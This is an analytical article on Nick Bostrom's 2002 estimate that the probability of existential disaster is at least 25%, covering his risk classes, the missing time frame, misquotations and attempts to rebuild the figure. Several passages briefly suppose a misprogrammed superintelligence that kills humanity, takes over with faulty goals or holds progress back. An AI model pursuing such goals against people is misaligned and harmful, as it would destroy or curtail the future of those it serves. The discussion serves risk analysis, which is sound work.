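# Nick Bostrom's 2002 judgment that the probability of existential disaster is not less than 25%

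## What did Bostrom say, and where did he say it?

In March 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper about how humanity might die out or lose its future for good. He called such an outcome an existential disaster, and late in the paper he put its probability at 25% or more. He offered the number as his own opinion, gave no time frame for it, and did not explain how he reached it. Writers on human survival have quoted it ever since, often in forms he did not use.

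Bostrom gave the 25% figure in section 8.6, "Weighing up the evidence", of *Existential Risks* (2002). He first says that, given the evidence, it seems unreasonable not to assign a "substantial probability" to the idea that "an existential disaster will do us in". He then writes, "My subjective opinion is that setting this probability lower than 25% would be misguided", and adds that "the best estimate may be considerably higher". He says that even at about 1% the subject would deserve very serious attention, because so much is at stake.

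These are three separate claims, and a reader could reject one without rejecting them all. "Substantial" has no number attached, so a reader could accept it and still think 25% too high. The 25% claim is bolder, and it is the only one that Bostrom marks as his subjective opinion. The remark about 1% does not depend on the other two. If someone had persuaded him that the true figure was 1%, he would have had to give up the 25%, but he could have kept his argument that the subject deserves attention.

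In the closing section, a few pages later, Bostrom grants that there is "a fairly broad range of differing estimates that responsible thinkers could make". This fits a little awkwardly with the word "misguided". Either that whole range lies above 25%, or a thinker can be both responsible and misguided. Bostrom doesn't say which he means. The second reading seems likelier, because he goes on to argue that reducing these risks should be a dominant concern despite the disagreement, and he would have little need to mention the disagreement if every responsible estimate were already high.

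Bostrom presents arguments before giving the 25% figure, but he does not show how he got the figure from them. He describes a method for calculating the chance of success: list the ways things could go wrong, give each a probability, add them up and subtract the total from one. But he never fills in the probabilities. He ranks the hazards roughly by likelihood, and says he means his ranking of the extinction scenarios more as a basis for discussion than as firm assertions. The closest thing to a measured rate is for asteroids and comets (a body 1 km or more across hits Earth about once every half million years), and he ranks that hazard tenth of eleven on the extinction list. Just before giving the figure, he writes that his more general arguments add constraints to the case from particular technologies, "although there is not room here to elaborate on the details".

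### A floor under the estimate

Bostrom says at the start of the paper that by "probability" he means the "best current subjective estimate". A subjective probability, or credence, is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given the available evidence. It differs from a measured frequency, such as the share of houses that burn down in a year, which an insurer can get by counting. Nobody can count the planets where a species like ours suffered an existential disaster, so any probability of one has to be a credence of some sort.

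He then gives only a lower bound instead of that estimate. Someone who accepts his sentence could put the probability at 26%, 50% or 80%. Bostrom gives no upper bound, but he plainly thinks the outcome is still open, since he writes that with technology "we have some chance" of avoiding disaster and spends the last section on how to improve that chance.

Reporting that Bostrom "estimated the risk at 25%" understates his view, because he gives 25% as a minimum and says the best estimate may be considerably higher. His judgment is therefore compatible with an estimate of 60% but not with one of 10%.

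Michael Aird (2020) had the same difficulty when he compiled a public database of such estimates. He entered Bostrom's figure as "Probably at or above 25%" and put a question mark in the column for the number of years. Without a number of years, his spreadsheet could not convert the figure into a rate per century, and the cells show an error. The spreadsheet's average for total risk, about 18% per century, therefore leaves out Bostrom's figure, although it is among the best-known numbers on the list.

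### What he meant by an existential risk

Bostrom sorts risks by scope, which is the size of the group at risk, and by intensity, which is how badly the risk would affect each member. Three levels of scope and two of intensity make a grid of six cells, which he fills with examples.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of your car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
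| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |

The X in the grid marks existential risk. Bostrom adds probability as a third dimension, so a risk can belong in the X cell and still be very unlikely. His usual example is an asteroid strike that would kill everyone.

Bostrom uses "terminal" to cover more than death. A terminal outcome either annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly, in a way that radically reduces their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. His examples include a lifetime prison sentence or permanent severe brain injury for a person, and permanent enslavement for a people. His formal definition of existential risk applies the same broad sense to the whole species, describing a risk "where an adverse outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

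Because the definition includes the word "permanently", a world war with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, a global recession and even a worldwide dark age all count as endurable if humanity could recover. The definition also excludes a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, though Bostrom notes that it might be terminal for the cities under attack.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for setting the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that violence on a planetary scale falls into a lesser category. Bostrom partly anticipated this complaint, writing that to call a global risk endurable is "evidently not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious". That answers the charge of callousness better than the worry about priorities, since he goes on to argue that the X cell should come first. The 25%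 excludes wars, famines and pandemics from which people recover, so it refers to a much rarer kind of event than "global catastrophe" suggests, but it also includes futures in which humanity does not die out.

### From a talk in Palo Alto to a journal

The paper began as a talk that Bostrom gave in April 2001 in Palo Alto, California, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with molecular nanotechnology (the hoped-for ability to build machines atom by atom). On 12 May he told an internet mailing list, in a post titled *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2001), that he had a "presentable version" and would give the paper again at the Transvision conference in Berlin. He signed the post as a member of Yale's philosophy department. An undated note on the institute's website, Bostrom's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, describes the text as a "beefed-up version"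 of the talk, asks for comments and raises the possibility of making it a Foresight white paper.

Bostrom also gives an early form of the claim in the note, writing that the paper argues for a "substantial probability that we will fall victim to one of these risks". Neither announcement mentions 25%, but he later dated the figure to "a paper in 2001", so it was probably already in the draft.

The origin of the talk shows in the finished paper, which lists deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, ahead of nuclear war. The May 2001 abstract opens with only nanotechnology and machine intelligence, whereas the published one first mentions "well-known threats such as nuclear holocaust".

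Bostrom wrote the main text before the attacks of 11 September 2001. He says so in a footnote to a passage that recommends spending more of the defence budget on measures such as counter-terrorism and the monitoring of epidemics, and he adds that American priorities had since moved in that direction. Strictly, the footnote dates only that passage, but it makes it unlikely that the attacks influenced his estimate, which was published six months after them.

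Bostrom's paper appeared in volume 9 of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Mark Walker (2002), the editor-in-chief, announced it on 8 March in *New Issues of JET*. Oxford University's repository dates it to 1 March and marks it as peer reviewed. Copies on Bostrom's website carry an Oxford address, which has misled some readers about where he was working, but according to the repository's record he was still at Yale when the paper appeared.

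The journal was not a neutral venue. According to the *Journal History* of the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies, as the periodical is now called, Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded it in early 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and the bounds of our intelligence. The World Transhumanist Association, which the two men had also started, published the journal until 2004. The *Journal History* dates the change of name to *Journal of Evolution and Technology* to November 2004, but this must be wrong, since Molloy (2001), in *Re: Journal of Evolution and Technology*, was already quoting Walker's announcement of the new name in July 2001.

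Early papers in the Journal of Evolution and Technology included one by the roboticist Hans Moravec on when computers will match the human brain, one by the economist Robin Hanson on explosive economic growth, and a survey of attitudes to freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. The editors welcomed subjects that mainstream journals avoid as too speculative, and they have accepted about a fifth of submissions.

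Bostrom published in a journal that he had co-founded and once edited, though Walker was in charge by then and Bostrom thanks several anonymous referees. His ties to the journal matter little to the 25% figure. The referees could judge whether the classification was clear and the arguments sound, but no referee, even at a more prestigious journal, could have checked a number given without a derivation. The transhumanist setting matters more, because it bears on what he counted as a disaster. Someone who hopes that humanity will become something greater will see a future in which it never does so as a loss on the largest scale, and Bostrom's definition treats it as one. Beard and Torres (2024), in their history of the field, describe its first phase as resting on an "explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview".

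Bostrom thanks John Leslie and Hanson, among others, for comments. Leslie, a Canadian philosopher, had written a book on human extinction and was a leading defender of the doomsday argument, which takes our early place in the order of human births as evidence that few people will come after us. Hanson had coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever highly improbable step explains why we see no alien civilisations. Bostrom discusses both ideas shortly before he gives his figure, but he says that neither is the basis for it. In his view, the Great Filter could tell us little given what biologists knew at the time, and applying the doomsday argument to our own case would be a mistake.

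### How the claim gets retold

Bostrom's sentence doesn't mention extinction, which is only part of what his definition covers, and he sets no time limit on the figure. People retelling it tend to simplify it to a 25% chance that humanity will go extinct this century.

*The likelihood of extinction*, on the reference site Effective Altruism Concepts, correctly notes that Bostrom names no date, but it mistakenly gives his odds "that humans will go extinct" as greater than 25%. His estimate was for existential disaster, which is broader than extinction. The mistake is understandable, since his paper is subtitled "Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards". Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025) explains that existential risk also includes irrecoverable collapse and some dystopian futures, but uses the term interchangeably with extinction risk because the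 review is about extinction.

Bostrom contributed to the confusion. In *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (2006), a short article for the World Economic Forum's annual magazine, he repeated that a figure under 25% would be misguided. He placed this directly after Leslie's estimate of a more than 30% chance of extinction within five hundred years and the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that our present civilisation had no better than even odds of surviving the century. In the next paragraph he wrote that "the probability of extinction" would be worth taking seriously even at 5% or 1%. A hurried reader could easily assume that Bostrom's own figure was for extinction, like Leslie's, and for this century, like Rees's.

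The blog post *Doom soon?* (2006), which cites the same article, misreports Bostrom more seriously, attributing to him the view that humankind has about a 50% chance of being annihilated this century. The only even odds in the article are Rees's, and he was talking about the survival of civilisation.

In the 2002 paper, in the paragraph after the 25% figure, Bostrom writes that the greatest risks "on the time-scale of a couple of centuries or less" appear to come from the activities of advanced civilisations. He is comparing sources of risk there, and he does not say that the 25% covers the same period.

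## What was the 25% a probability of?

The 25% covers every kind of existential disaster, and Bostrom counts a wide range of futures as disasters. He sorts them into four classes, which he calls bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers.

Bostrom sorts existential disasters mostly by whether humanity reaches "posthumanity", his word for a society of technologically highly enhanced beings who would live much longer than we do and have much greater physical and intellectual abilities. In a crunch, humanity never reaches posthumanity. In a shriek or a whimper, it does, but ends up with only a small part of what it could have had. A bang is a sudden extinction, which could happen before or after humanity reaches posthumanity.

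| Class | What happens | Scenarios on Bostrom's list | How likely he thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology; nuclear war; shutdown of a simulation we live in; badly programmed superintelligence; an engineered germ; a nanotechnology accident; a physics disaster; natural disease; an asteroid or comet; runaway global warming; something unforeseen | He gives no overall weight |
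| Crunch | Human life goes on, but humanity loses for good its potential to reach posthumanity | Resource depletion or ecological destruction; a world government or other static order that stops progress; "dysgenic" pressures; technological arrest; something unforeseen | "Much smaller" than a bang |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in a form that realises an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable | Takeover by one runaway mind; flawed superintelligence; a repressive global regime; something unforeseen | "Substantial" |
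| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value, or realises them only to a minuscule degree | Evolution that erodes our values; conquest by aliens; something unforeseen | "Significant" |

The simulation entry in the list of bangs refers to a working paper in which Bostrom argued that we may well be living inside a computer simulation run by a later civilisation, which could switch it off. He leaves out supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts, air pollution and several other hazards because he thinks them too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. He also considers whether humanity might one day decide to stop reproducing. He says that if it really were better not to exist, we should not count that as a disaster. So even counting sudden extinction as a disaster assumes that existing is no worse than not existing.

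A crunch can start with the same event as a bang. An all-out nuclear war might kill everyone, or it might leave survivors who never rebuild because earlier generations had used up the most accessible coal and oil. Bostrom thinks good records of our technology would make recovery easier. He also considers a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement taking over the world and keeping power through surveillance or mind control. He largely dismisses "dysgenic" pressures, a slow decline in intellectual ability through natural selection, because he expects other developments to make such a decline irrelevant long before it had any effect. He says he would look more closely at crunches if technological and economic development slowed substantially.

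In a shriek, somebody or something gains control of the posthuman world and uses it badly. This could be an "upload", a mind moved from a brain to a computer that imitates the brain's workings. An upload could make itself smarter, and each smarter version would be better at making the next, until one person's upload was far smarter than everyone else and could stop them from catching up. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence might do as much damage, and so might an intolerant world government. Bostrom admits that nobody can say which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable, but he thinks these would count "under most reasonable interpretations".

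### How much of the 25% is extinction?

Bostrom's remarks about likelihood are too vague to divide the 25% among the classes, and he directly compares only crunches and bangs. To use invented numbers, someone could give bangs 12%, crunches 1%, shrieks 8% and whimpers 5%, for a total of 26%, without contradicting anything in the paper, though sudden extinction would make up less than half of that total. Giving bangs 40% would also be consistent with the paper. The paper therefore does not commit him to any particular minimum for extinction.

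The phrase "will do us in" sounds like extinction alone, but in the next paragraph Bostrom looks for the greatest risks in "each of the four categories".

The extinction of our species would also not necessarily be an existential disaster. Bostrom's definition concerns the loss of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or of its potential, so his 25% does not include a case in which our descendants gradually replaced *Homo sapiens* with something that went on to realise most of what is worth having.

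### The evolutionary whimper

In the least familiar scenario on the four lists, evolution erodes our values. Bostrom outlines this scenario in an appendix as a chain of eleven steps, which he calls a "suggestive narrative" rather than a proof.

He first argues that the evidence for progress in evolution is weak. Simple replicators on Earth did eventually evolve into human beings, but only a planet where something like that had happened would contain anyone to notice it. Because of this bias, called an observation selection effect, we can learn little from our own case about whether evolution generally leads to richer forms of life. Human evolution also hasn't stopped, though it appears to have, because a human generation takes at least about fifteen years and natural selection therefore changes us very slowly.

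Uploads and other machine minds would not have that limit. With enough resources, they could copy themselves almost instantly. They could also predict which traits would succeed and rewrite themselves without waiting for rivals to displace them. Evolution could then be much faster than it has ever been among animals.

Selection would favour whatever was most productive, which might not be what we care about. Bostrom uses the word "hobbyists" for those who spend some of their resources on unproductive things. His example of a thing worth protecting is play, which presumably evolved because it was useful to our ancestors, and which we happen to value as well. The useful activities of the future might not be ones we would value, and they might not even involve consciousness.

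How much the hobbyists would lose depends on property rights. Suppose hobbyists and their rivals start with equal wealth, and the hobbyists' grows by 1.8% a year while their rivals' grows by 2%. After a thousand years the hobbyists would hold only about 12% of the total, although they would own more than fifty million times what they started with. Bostrom thinks something like this would happen if property rights held almost perfectly, even across cosmic distances, and he is unsure whether the loss would be great enough to count as a whimper. If property rights failed, more efficient competitors could take what the hobbyists had, and the hobbyists would die out.

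A government could protect the hobbyists by taxing everybody else. Bostrom calls this directed evolution, but he argues that a society that subsidises its hobbyists will fall behind one that does not. The policy may therefore work only if there is a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, which he calls a singleton. It could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and could contain many different groups living in their own ways. He leaves open whether a singleton will ever form.

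The argument concludes that an evolutionary whimper "may be the result" if no singleton forms and selection does not happen to favour the activities we value. This is a fair case for taking the possibility seriously, but it doesn't help us estimate its probability, because Bostrom doesn't say how likely either condition is. The argument also assumes that there will be minds that can copy themselves easily, and that competition between them will go on for a very long time.

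He mentions a related scenario from a paper by Robin Hanson, which argues that a race to colonise space could use up the resources of the cosmos, because the winners would be those who spent everything they had on sending out more probes. In both scenarios the existential disaster might come long after the decision that caused it, and could become unavoidable while everyone was still prospering. Bostrom says that near-term choices may determine whether we go down such a track, and that the process could be difficult or impossible to halt once it had begun.

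He is much less worried about the other whimper, in which our descendants spread across galaxies and then meet hostile aliens with better technology. It counts as a whimper because conquering so large a civilisation would take a long time. He gives it a significant probability, but says that an encounter any time soon is very unlikely and that we can safely leave the problem to future generations.

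### Cases that strain the definition

Technological arrest, which Bostrom lists under crunches, means that the step to posthumanity is too difficult for us ever to take. By this definition, a peaceful and comfortable humanity that stayed at the technological level of 2002 for a million years would have suffered an existential disaster. Bostrom accepts this. He writes that without technology our chances of avoiding these risks would be "nil", and he argues from this that we should not blame technology for the danger it brings. But the "nil" follows from his definition alone, and it would hold even if a world without advanced technology were perfectly safe and pleasant. The 25% is therefore not a risk we could avoid by giving up on technological progress, because Bostrom puts the risk of giving up at 100%.

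Bostrom puts badly programmed superintelligence in more than one class. Among the bangs, he gives the example of a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Among the shrieks, he lists a superintelligence that takes over and pursues the faulty goals it was given. In a footnote to the list of crunches, he considers one that merely holds humanity back for ever. (The footnote has "whimper", which must be a slip for "crunch", given where it appears.) He thinks such a machine would have to be fairly limited, because a more capable one would itself be a form of posthumanity, which would make the case a shriek.

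That answer makes the calculating machine harder to classify. If a very capable machine is a form of posthumanity, then Earth-originating intelligent life has not died out when only the machine is left, and the example looks more like a shriek than a bang. The 25% is the same either way, because both are existential disasters. But the classification would matter to someone who wanted to know how much of the 25% was extinction, and anyone adding up the classes would have to avoid counting the same event twice.

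The oddest case concerns people alive today, many of whom would like to live long enough to become posthuman. Bostrom notes that one could treat fulfilling that wish as a large part of what makes a posthuman future desirable. On that view, even a smooth and successful transition could be a shriek if it came eighty years from now, because almost everyone now living would have died first, unless life extension or the freezing of bodies had saved them. In a footnote he adds that the current death rate, which he gives as 150,000 people a day (about 55 million a year), would then be part of an ongoing disaster.

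He says that this view involves "a profound axiological problem" (a problem about what is valuable), which he does not try to solve. He could hardly have based the 25% on this view. If every future in which most of us die before the transition counted as a disaster, a person could reach 25% just by doubting that life extension will arrive soon, without worrying about nanotechnology or nuclear war.

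### Objections to the definition

In *Endgame Philosophy*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods extend their complaint about the high bar to genocide, which Bostrom classes as a local risk. They argue that people who commit genocide are trying to change the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the earth, and that this fits his own description of a lasting constraint on humanity's potential. They also quote his remark that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst catastrophes of the past are "mere ripples" on the great sea of life, and say it shows a colonialist attitude that plays down Indigenous suffering.

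Part of this disagreement is about duration. Bostrom's definition of existential disaster would include a genocidal regime that took over the world and could never be removed, but not a genocide whose perpetrators are later defeated, even though the people they killed are gone for good. Including the latter would require believing that the loss of one people "drastically" curtails the potential of all of humanity. Schuster and Woods seem to believe something like that, and Bostrom does not.

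Bostrom keeps existential disasters in a separate category partly for a practical reason. Humanity has learned to handle wars and epidemics by trial and error, and that method fails for a disaster from which nobody recovers. One can accept this without accepting his claim that wars and epidemics have not significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness. His definition would work just as well without that claim.

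Schuster and Woods also object that the definition sets too high a standard for the future, making posthumanity an obligation rather than a possibility, so that anything less is "a catastrophic failure". Bostrom's inclusion of technological arrest is good evidence for this. They claim that a disaster on Bostrom's terms could be verified only after everyone was gone. This claim is weaker, because it is true of bangs but not of crunches or shrieks, which would leave people to see what had happened.

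Bostrom answered this kind of worry more fully in 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He argued that we may not yet know what outcome would be best for us, and should therefore keep our options open and preserve our ability to work it out. On this account, a crunch is bad because it takes away choice, and someone can regret that without wanting to become posthuman. I think most people who are undecided about human enhancement could accept that. The argument will not persuade someone who has concluded that ordinary human life is good enough, because for that person a permanent halt takes away nothing of value.

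In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the writer calls Bostrom's conception of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" while discussing a superintelligence that would itself be a human artefact or the descendant of one. A transhumanist who welcomed such a successor would count fewer futures as disasters than Bostrom does.

These disagreements about value carry over into the probability. Two people could agree on how likely each course of events over the next thousand years was and still give different probabilities of existential disaster, because they disagree about which outcomes are bad enough to count. The forum page *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* quotes a summary in which three researchers who had surveyed such estimates raise concerns about this, noting that terms like "existential catastrophe" can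 be both normative and non-normative, meaning they can both judge an outcome and describe it.

Some of the proposed changes would move the number a long way. If the definition included every genocide and world war, the last two centuries suggest that the probability over a couple of centuries would be close to 100%, and a minimum of 25% would be far too low to be informative. If the definition no longer counted a failure to become posthuman, the number would fall, though perhaps not by much, since the clearest examples of that failure are crunches, which Bostrom thinks much less likely than bangs. The effect on shrieks is harder to judge, because they range from a permanent tyranny, which nearly everyone would call terrible, to a pleasant world that achieves a tenth of its potential, which only someone with very high hopes would call a disaster.

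### The classes of 2013

In the 2013 paper Bostrom dropped the four names and the reliance on posthumanity. The new benchmark was technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation can produce goods and control nature about as well as is feasibly possible. He sorted the disasters again:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because it collapses and does not recover, or because it levels off.
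- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them permanently.

The new classes closely but not exactly match bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A sudden extinction after maturity would be a bang in the old scheme and subsequent ruination in the new one. If ordinary humans slowly dwindled to nothing over thousands of years, that would be human extinction in the new scheme but would fit none of the old classes, because it would not be sudden, human life would not continue and no posthuman civilisation would have arisen.

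The change of scheme mostly redistributes the 25% among the classes, because the general definition stayed nearly the same. An existential risk in the 2013 paper is still one that threatens extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential, and *Endgame Philosophy* notes that Bostrom continued to insist on harm that affects all future generations and goes beyond the endurable. The total might rise a little, because technological maturity is a higher bar than posthumanity. A society of enhanced beings that stopped developing halfway would now count as stagnation, even if it would not have been narrow enough to count as a shriek in the 2002 scheme.

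When Bostrom said in 2002 that a crunch was much less likely than a bang, he was talking about never reaching posthumanity. Permanent stagnation covers more than that, so his remark does not show how likely he thought permanent stagnation was.

### The missing deadline

The 25% is hard to interpret because Bostrom doesn't say what period it covers. Parts of the paper suggest that he was thinking of the next century or two. He writes of "the existential risks that we will encounter in the 21st century", and when he compares natural hazards with man-made ones he asks what might strike us down "in the next century or two". But the paper also includes whimpers, which could take far longer, and one of them involves an intergalactic civilisation.

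Alternatively, the period might end with an event rather than on a date. When Bostrom explains how to add up the risks, he describes the result as "our chances of creating a posthuman world". The phrase is slightly loose, since shrieks and whimpers happen in posthuman worlds, but it suggests he saw the main danger as a passage that humanity either gets through or doesn't. The 25% would then be the minimum chance of failing to get through, however long the passage took.

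The annual risk implied by a 25% chance of disaster depends heavily on the period chosen. If the chance of disaster is the same every year, *h*, then the chance of getting through *t* years without one is (1 − *h*)^*t*. Setting this equal to 0.75 gives *h* = 1 − 0.75^(1/*t*).

| Period covered by the 25% | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.29% | 25% |
| 200 years | 0.14% | 13.4% |
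| 500 years | 0.058% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 years | 0.029% | 2.8% |

Since the 25% is a minimum, so are these rates. The rates in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of ten. If the 25% is instead the risk for one century, and every later century carries the same risk, the total risk is 44% after two centuries, 76% after five and 94% after ten.

Over an unlimited future, any constant yearly risk of existential disaster eventually becomes a certainty. Even a chance of one in a million per year adds up to 25% after about 288,000 years, roughly as long as our species has existed. So if Bostrom meant the figure to cover all of the future, and if the yearly risk never changes, his claim was so weak that almost everyone would have to agree with it, including people who think this century is very safe.

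A 25% probability with no time limit is informative only if the risk falls fast enough over time. Suppose the risk, measured as a rate so that it can be added across centuries, halves every century. A total of 25% over the whole future then means a 13.4% chance of disaster in the first century, about 6.9% in the second and about 3.5% in the third, where the later figures assume no disaster has happened before then. Humanity has a 75% chance of never suffering a disaster. Someone who puts the total at 1% must believe that the risk is already tiny or that it will soon vanish.

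Bostrom has some reasons to expect the risk to fall over time. He calls the time between the invention of dangerous nanotechnology and the deployment of defences against it "a period of vulnerability", and he thinks that a superintelligence, if we survived its arrival, would help to reduce other risks. He does not expect the risk to reach zero, because a collapse of the vacuum that began in a distant galaxy a billion years ago could arrive at any moment. If that hazard were small enough, it alone would still allow the probability of disaster over unlimited time to be well below 100%. He does not count the eventual exhaustion of the universe's resources as an existential disaster, since a civilisation that lasted until then would have realised a good part of its potential. If he did, every species would eventually suffer one.

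I think the passage towards posthumanity fits the paper best, and Bostrom probably expected most of the danger to fall within a couple of centuries. He calls the scenarios with the longest delays a concern for long-term strategy or for future generations, and nearly all the others depend on technologies that he thought were coming soon. But this is a guess about what he had in mind, and nobody can turn the 25% into a rate per century without adding an assumption he didn't state.

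The date of a disaster can also be unclear. If a colonisation race makes a whimper inevitable in 2150 but the loss is complete only a million years later, a count of disasters before 2200 could include it or leave it out. For an evolutionary whimper, Bostrom seems to care about when the outcome is settled, since he thinks the only feasible way to avoid such a whimper may be to prevent the process from starting.

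### How compilations list the figure

Bostrom gave no period for his estimate, so Aird put a question mark there in his list of such estimates. For John Leslie's figure of at least 30%, Aird entered 500 years, which comes to 6.9% per century. For Martin Rees's even odds he entered 97 years, which comes to 51% per century. Without the periods, these two estimates would look much closer together than they are.

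Leaving Bostrom out made little difference to Aird's average, a simple mean of eight entries that came to 18.2% per century. Including the 25% would have raised the mean to 19.0% if Aird had assumed it covered 100 years, or lowered it to 16.8% if he had assumed 500. Either choice would also have treated Bostrom's minimum as an estimate, though Aird did the same with Leslie's.

The list also includes two figures from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2120 at about one in six, and the chance that humanity avoids every such catastrophe and eventually fulfils its potential at about one in two. Together, these imply that even if we get through the next century, there is still about a two in five chance of falling short later. Bostrom's 25% falls between Ord's risk for the century and his risk for the whole future, so whether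 the two disagree depends on the deadline, which Bostrom left out. Another entry, from the philosopher William MacAskill, gives 1% for existential risk in the 21st century. If that rate never changed, the total would reach 25% after about 2,900 years, so MacAskill could accept an undated 25%.

Aird noted beside the entry that he had not properly read Bostrom's paper, and that the figure appears in the appendix to another survey. That survey, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2019), reviewed published claims about the probability of existential hazards. An earlier version, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018), did not include the figure. Rowe and Beard arranged its appendix by type of hazard, with headings such as nuclear war, asteroids and climate change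 but none for total risk. Bostrom does appear under asteroids, for the rate at which large bodies hit the Earth. They took that rate from "Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?", where he had also repeated the more famous 25%.

Rowe and Beard also describe a habit that helps explain what has happened to Bostrom's figure. When a researcher gives a range or only a lower bound for a probability, policy makers and journalists tend to turn it into a single prediction, sometimes by taking one of the bounds. They do this partly because it is hard to calculate expected costs and benefits from an imprecise number.

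## Can the figure be rebuilt from the hazards he listed?

Bostrom lists 23 ways humanity could lose its future, counting the "something unforeseen" entry he adds to each of his four classes. Nobody can check the 25% by adding them up, because he gave no probabilities for the individual hazards. Trying to rebuild the figure is still useful because it shows how much the total depends on guesses and how later findings about particular hazards affect it.

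### How the sum works

Bostrom's direct method adds up the probabilities of the hazards and subtracts the total from one. His indirect method instead reasons from general facts about the world, such as the absence of visible aliens. To use the direct method well, he says, we would want to know how much harder it is to build a worldwide defence against self-replicating machines than to build the machines. We would also want to know whether superintelligence, a mind far more capable than ours, will arrive before advanced nanotechnology.

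Probabilities can be added when the outcomes are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can both happen. Extinction by asteroid and extinction by virus are mutually exclusive, since humanity can die out only once. Addition is therefore correct if each number is the chance that a particular hazard is the one that kills us. But people often estimate a hazard's probability as though nothing else would go wrong first. Adding these estimates counts some futures twice, such as those in which a virus would have killed everyone if an asteroid had not already done so.

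If the hazards are independent (the chance of one is the same whether or not another strikes), the right total is one minus the chance of escaping all of them:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose there are five independent hazards, each with an invented 5.6% chance of causing disaster. The chance of escaping all five is 0.944⁵, or 75%, so the chance of disaster is 25%. Adding the five chances gives 28%, which is too high. The error grows with the number of hazards. For twenty, adding gives an impossible 112%, while multiplying as above gives 68%.

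Real hazards are seldom independent, because the same conditions make many of them worse. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments learn to cooperate. If they do, each of the five invented hazards has a 1% chance of happening, and if they don't, each has a 10.2% chance. Every hazard still has a 5.6% chance overall, but the chance of at least one disaster falls to about 23%, because the disasters tend to occur in the same futures.

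Hazards can also combine, which raises the total. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that after a nuclear war, the world might not be able to gather the resources to divert an asteroid. Someone who judged each hazard alone would miss that case.

These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about any single hazard. For an attack with self-replicating machines to kill everyone, somebody must be able to build the machines, the machines must arrive before a defence does, a person willing to use them must get hold of them, that person must release them, and the release must kill everyone. If each of these five steps has a 40% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 1%. At 60% a step it is about 8%, and at 80% about 33%. These numbers are invented too, but they show that one hazard could supply the whole 25% or almost none of it.

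### The order of the bangs

Bostrom ranks deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the sudden extinctions. He imagines robots the size of bacteria that copy themselves and feed on organic matter. Someone could destroy the biosphere by releasing them to eat, poison or burn it, or to block out the sunlight. He expects a period of vulnerability because he thinks such a robot would be considerably easier to design than a defence against it. Regulators would struggle because the work doesn't need rare isotopes or large factories.

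States with a defence against small attacks might still destroy each other. Bostrom cites an argument that nanotechnology would be less stable than nuclear weapons, because each side would have strong reasons to keep arming (arms-race instability) and to strike first in a crisis (crisis instability).

He puts nuclear war second, arguing only that we can't be sure it wouldn't kill everyone. Scientists did not understand the climatic effects well, and future arms races could produce larger arsenals than the Cold War did, since the world had about ten times as much plutonium as its warheads contained. These are good reasons to include nuclear war, but they don't explain why he ranks it second.

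In a footnote, Bostrom reports that President Kennedy once put the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union at between one in three and even. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly thought it certain that a nuclear war would happen and kill everyone. Bostrom adopts neither estimate, and the Cold War ended without a nuclear war.

Bostrom lists the shutdown of a simulated world third and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. His case for the fourth is brief, and he assumes that the machine's intellectual advantage would give it the power to wipe us out.

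Bostrom lists an engineered germ fifth, and he had recent evidence of the danger. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice reported that they had produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus doesn't affect people, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. Bostrom was most troubled that the researchers had quickly published the work, because he could not see how open research programmes would contain such information.

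He ranks a nanotechnology accident sixth, below deliberate misuse, because engineers could prevent one by building machines that cannot copy themselves or that depend on a chemical not found in nature. He adds that armies might not be so careful.

Bostrom ranked "something unforeseen" seventh, so he thought a hazard nobody had imagined was roughly as likely to kill everyone as a nanotechnology accident, and more likely to do so than any of the four hazards below it. This entry is a problem for the direct method because nobody can study the causes of an unknown hazard. Any estimate of its probability has to rely on a general sense of how dangerous new discoveries tend to be.

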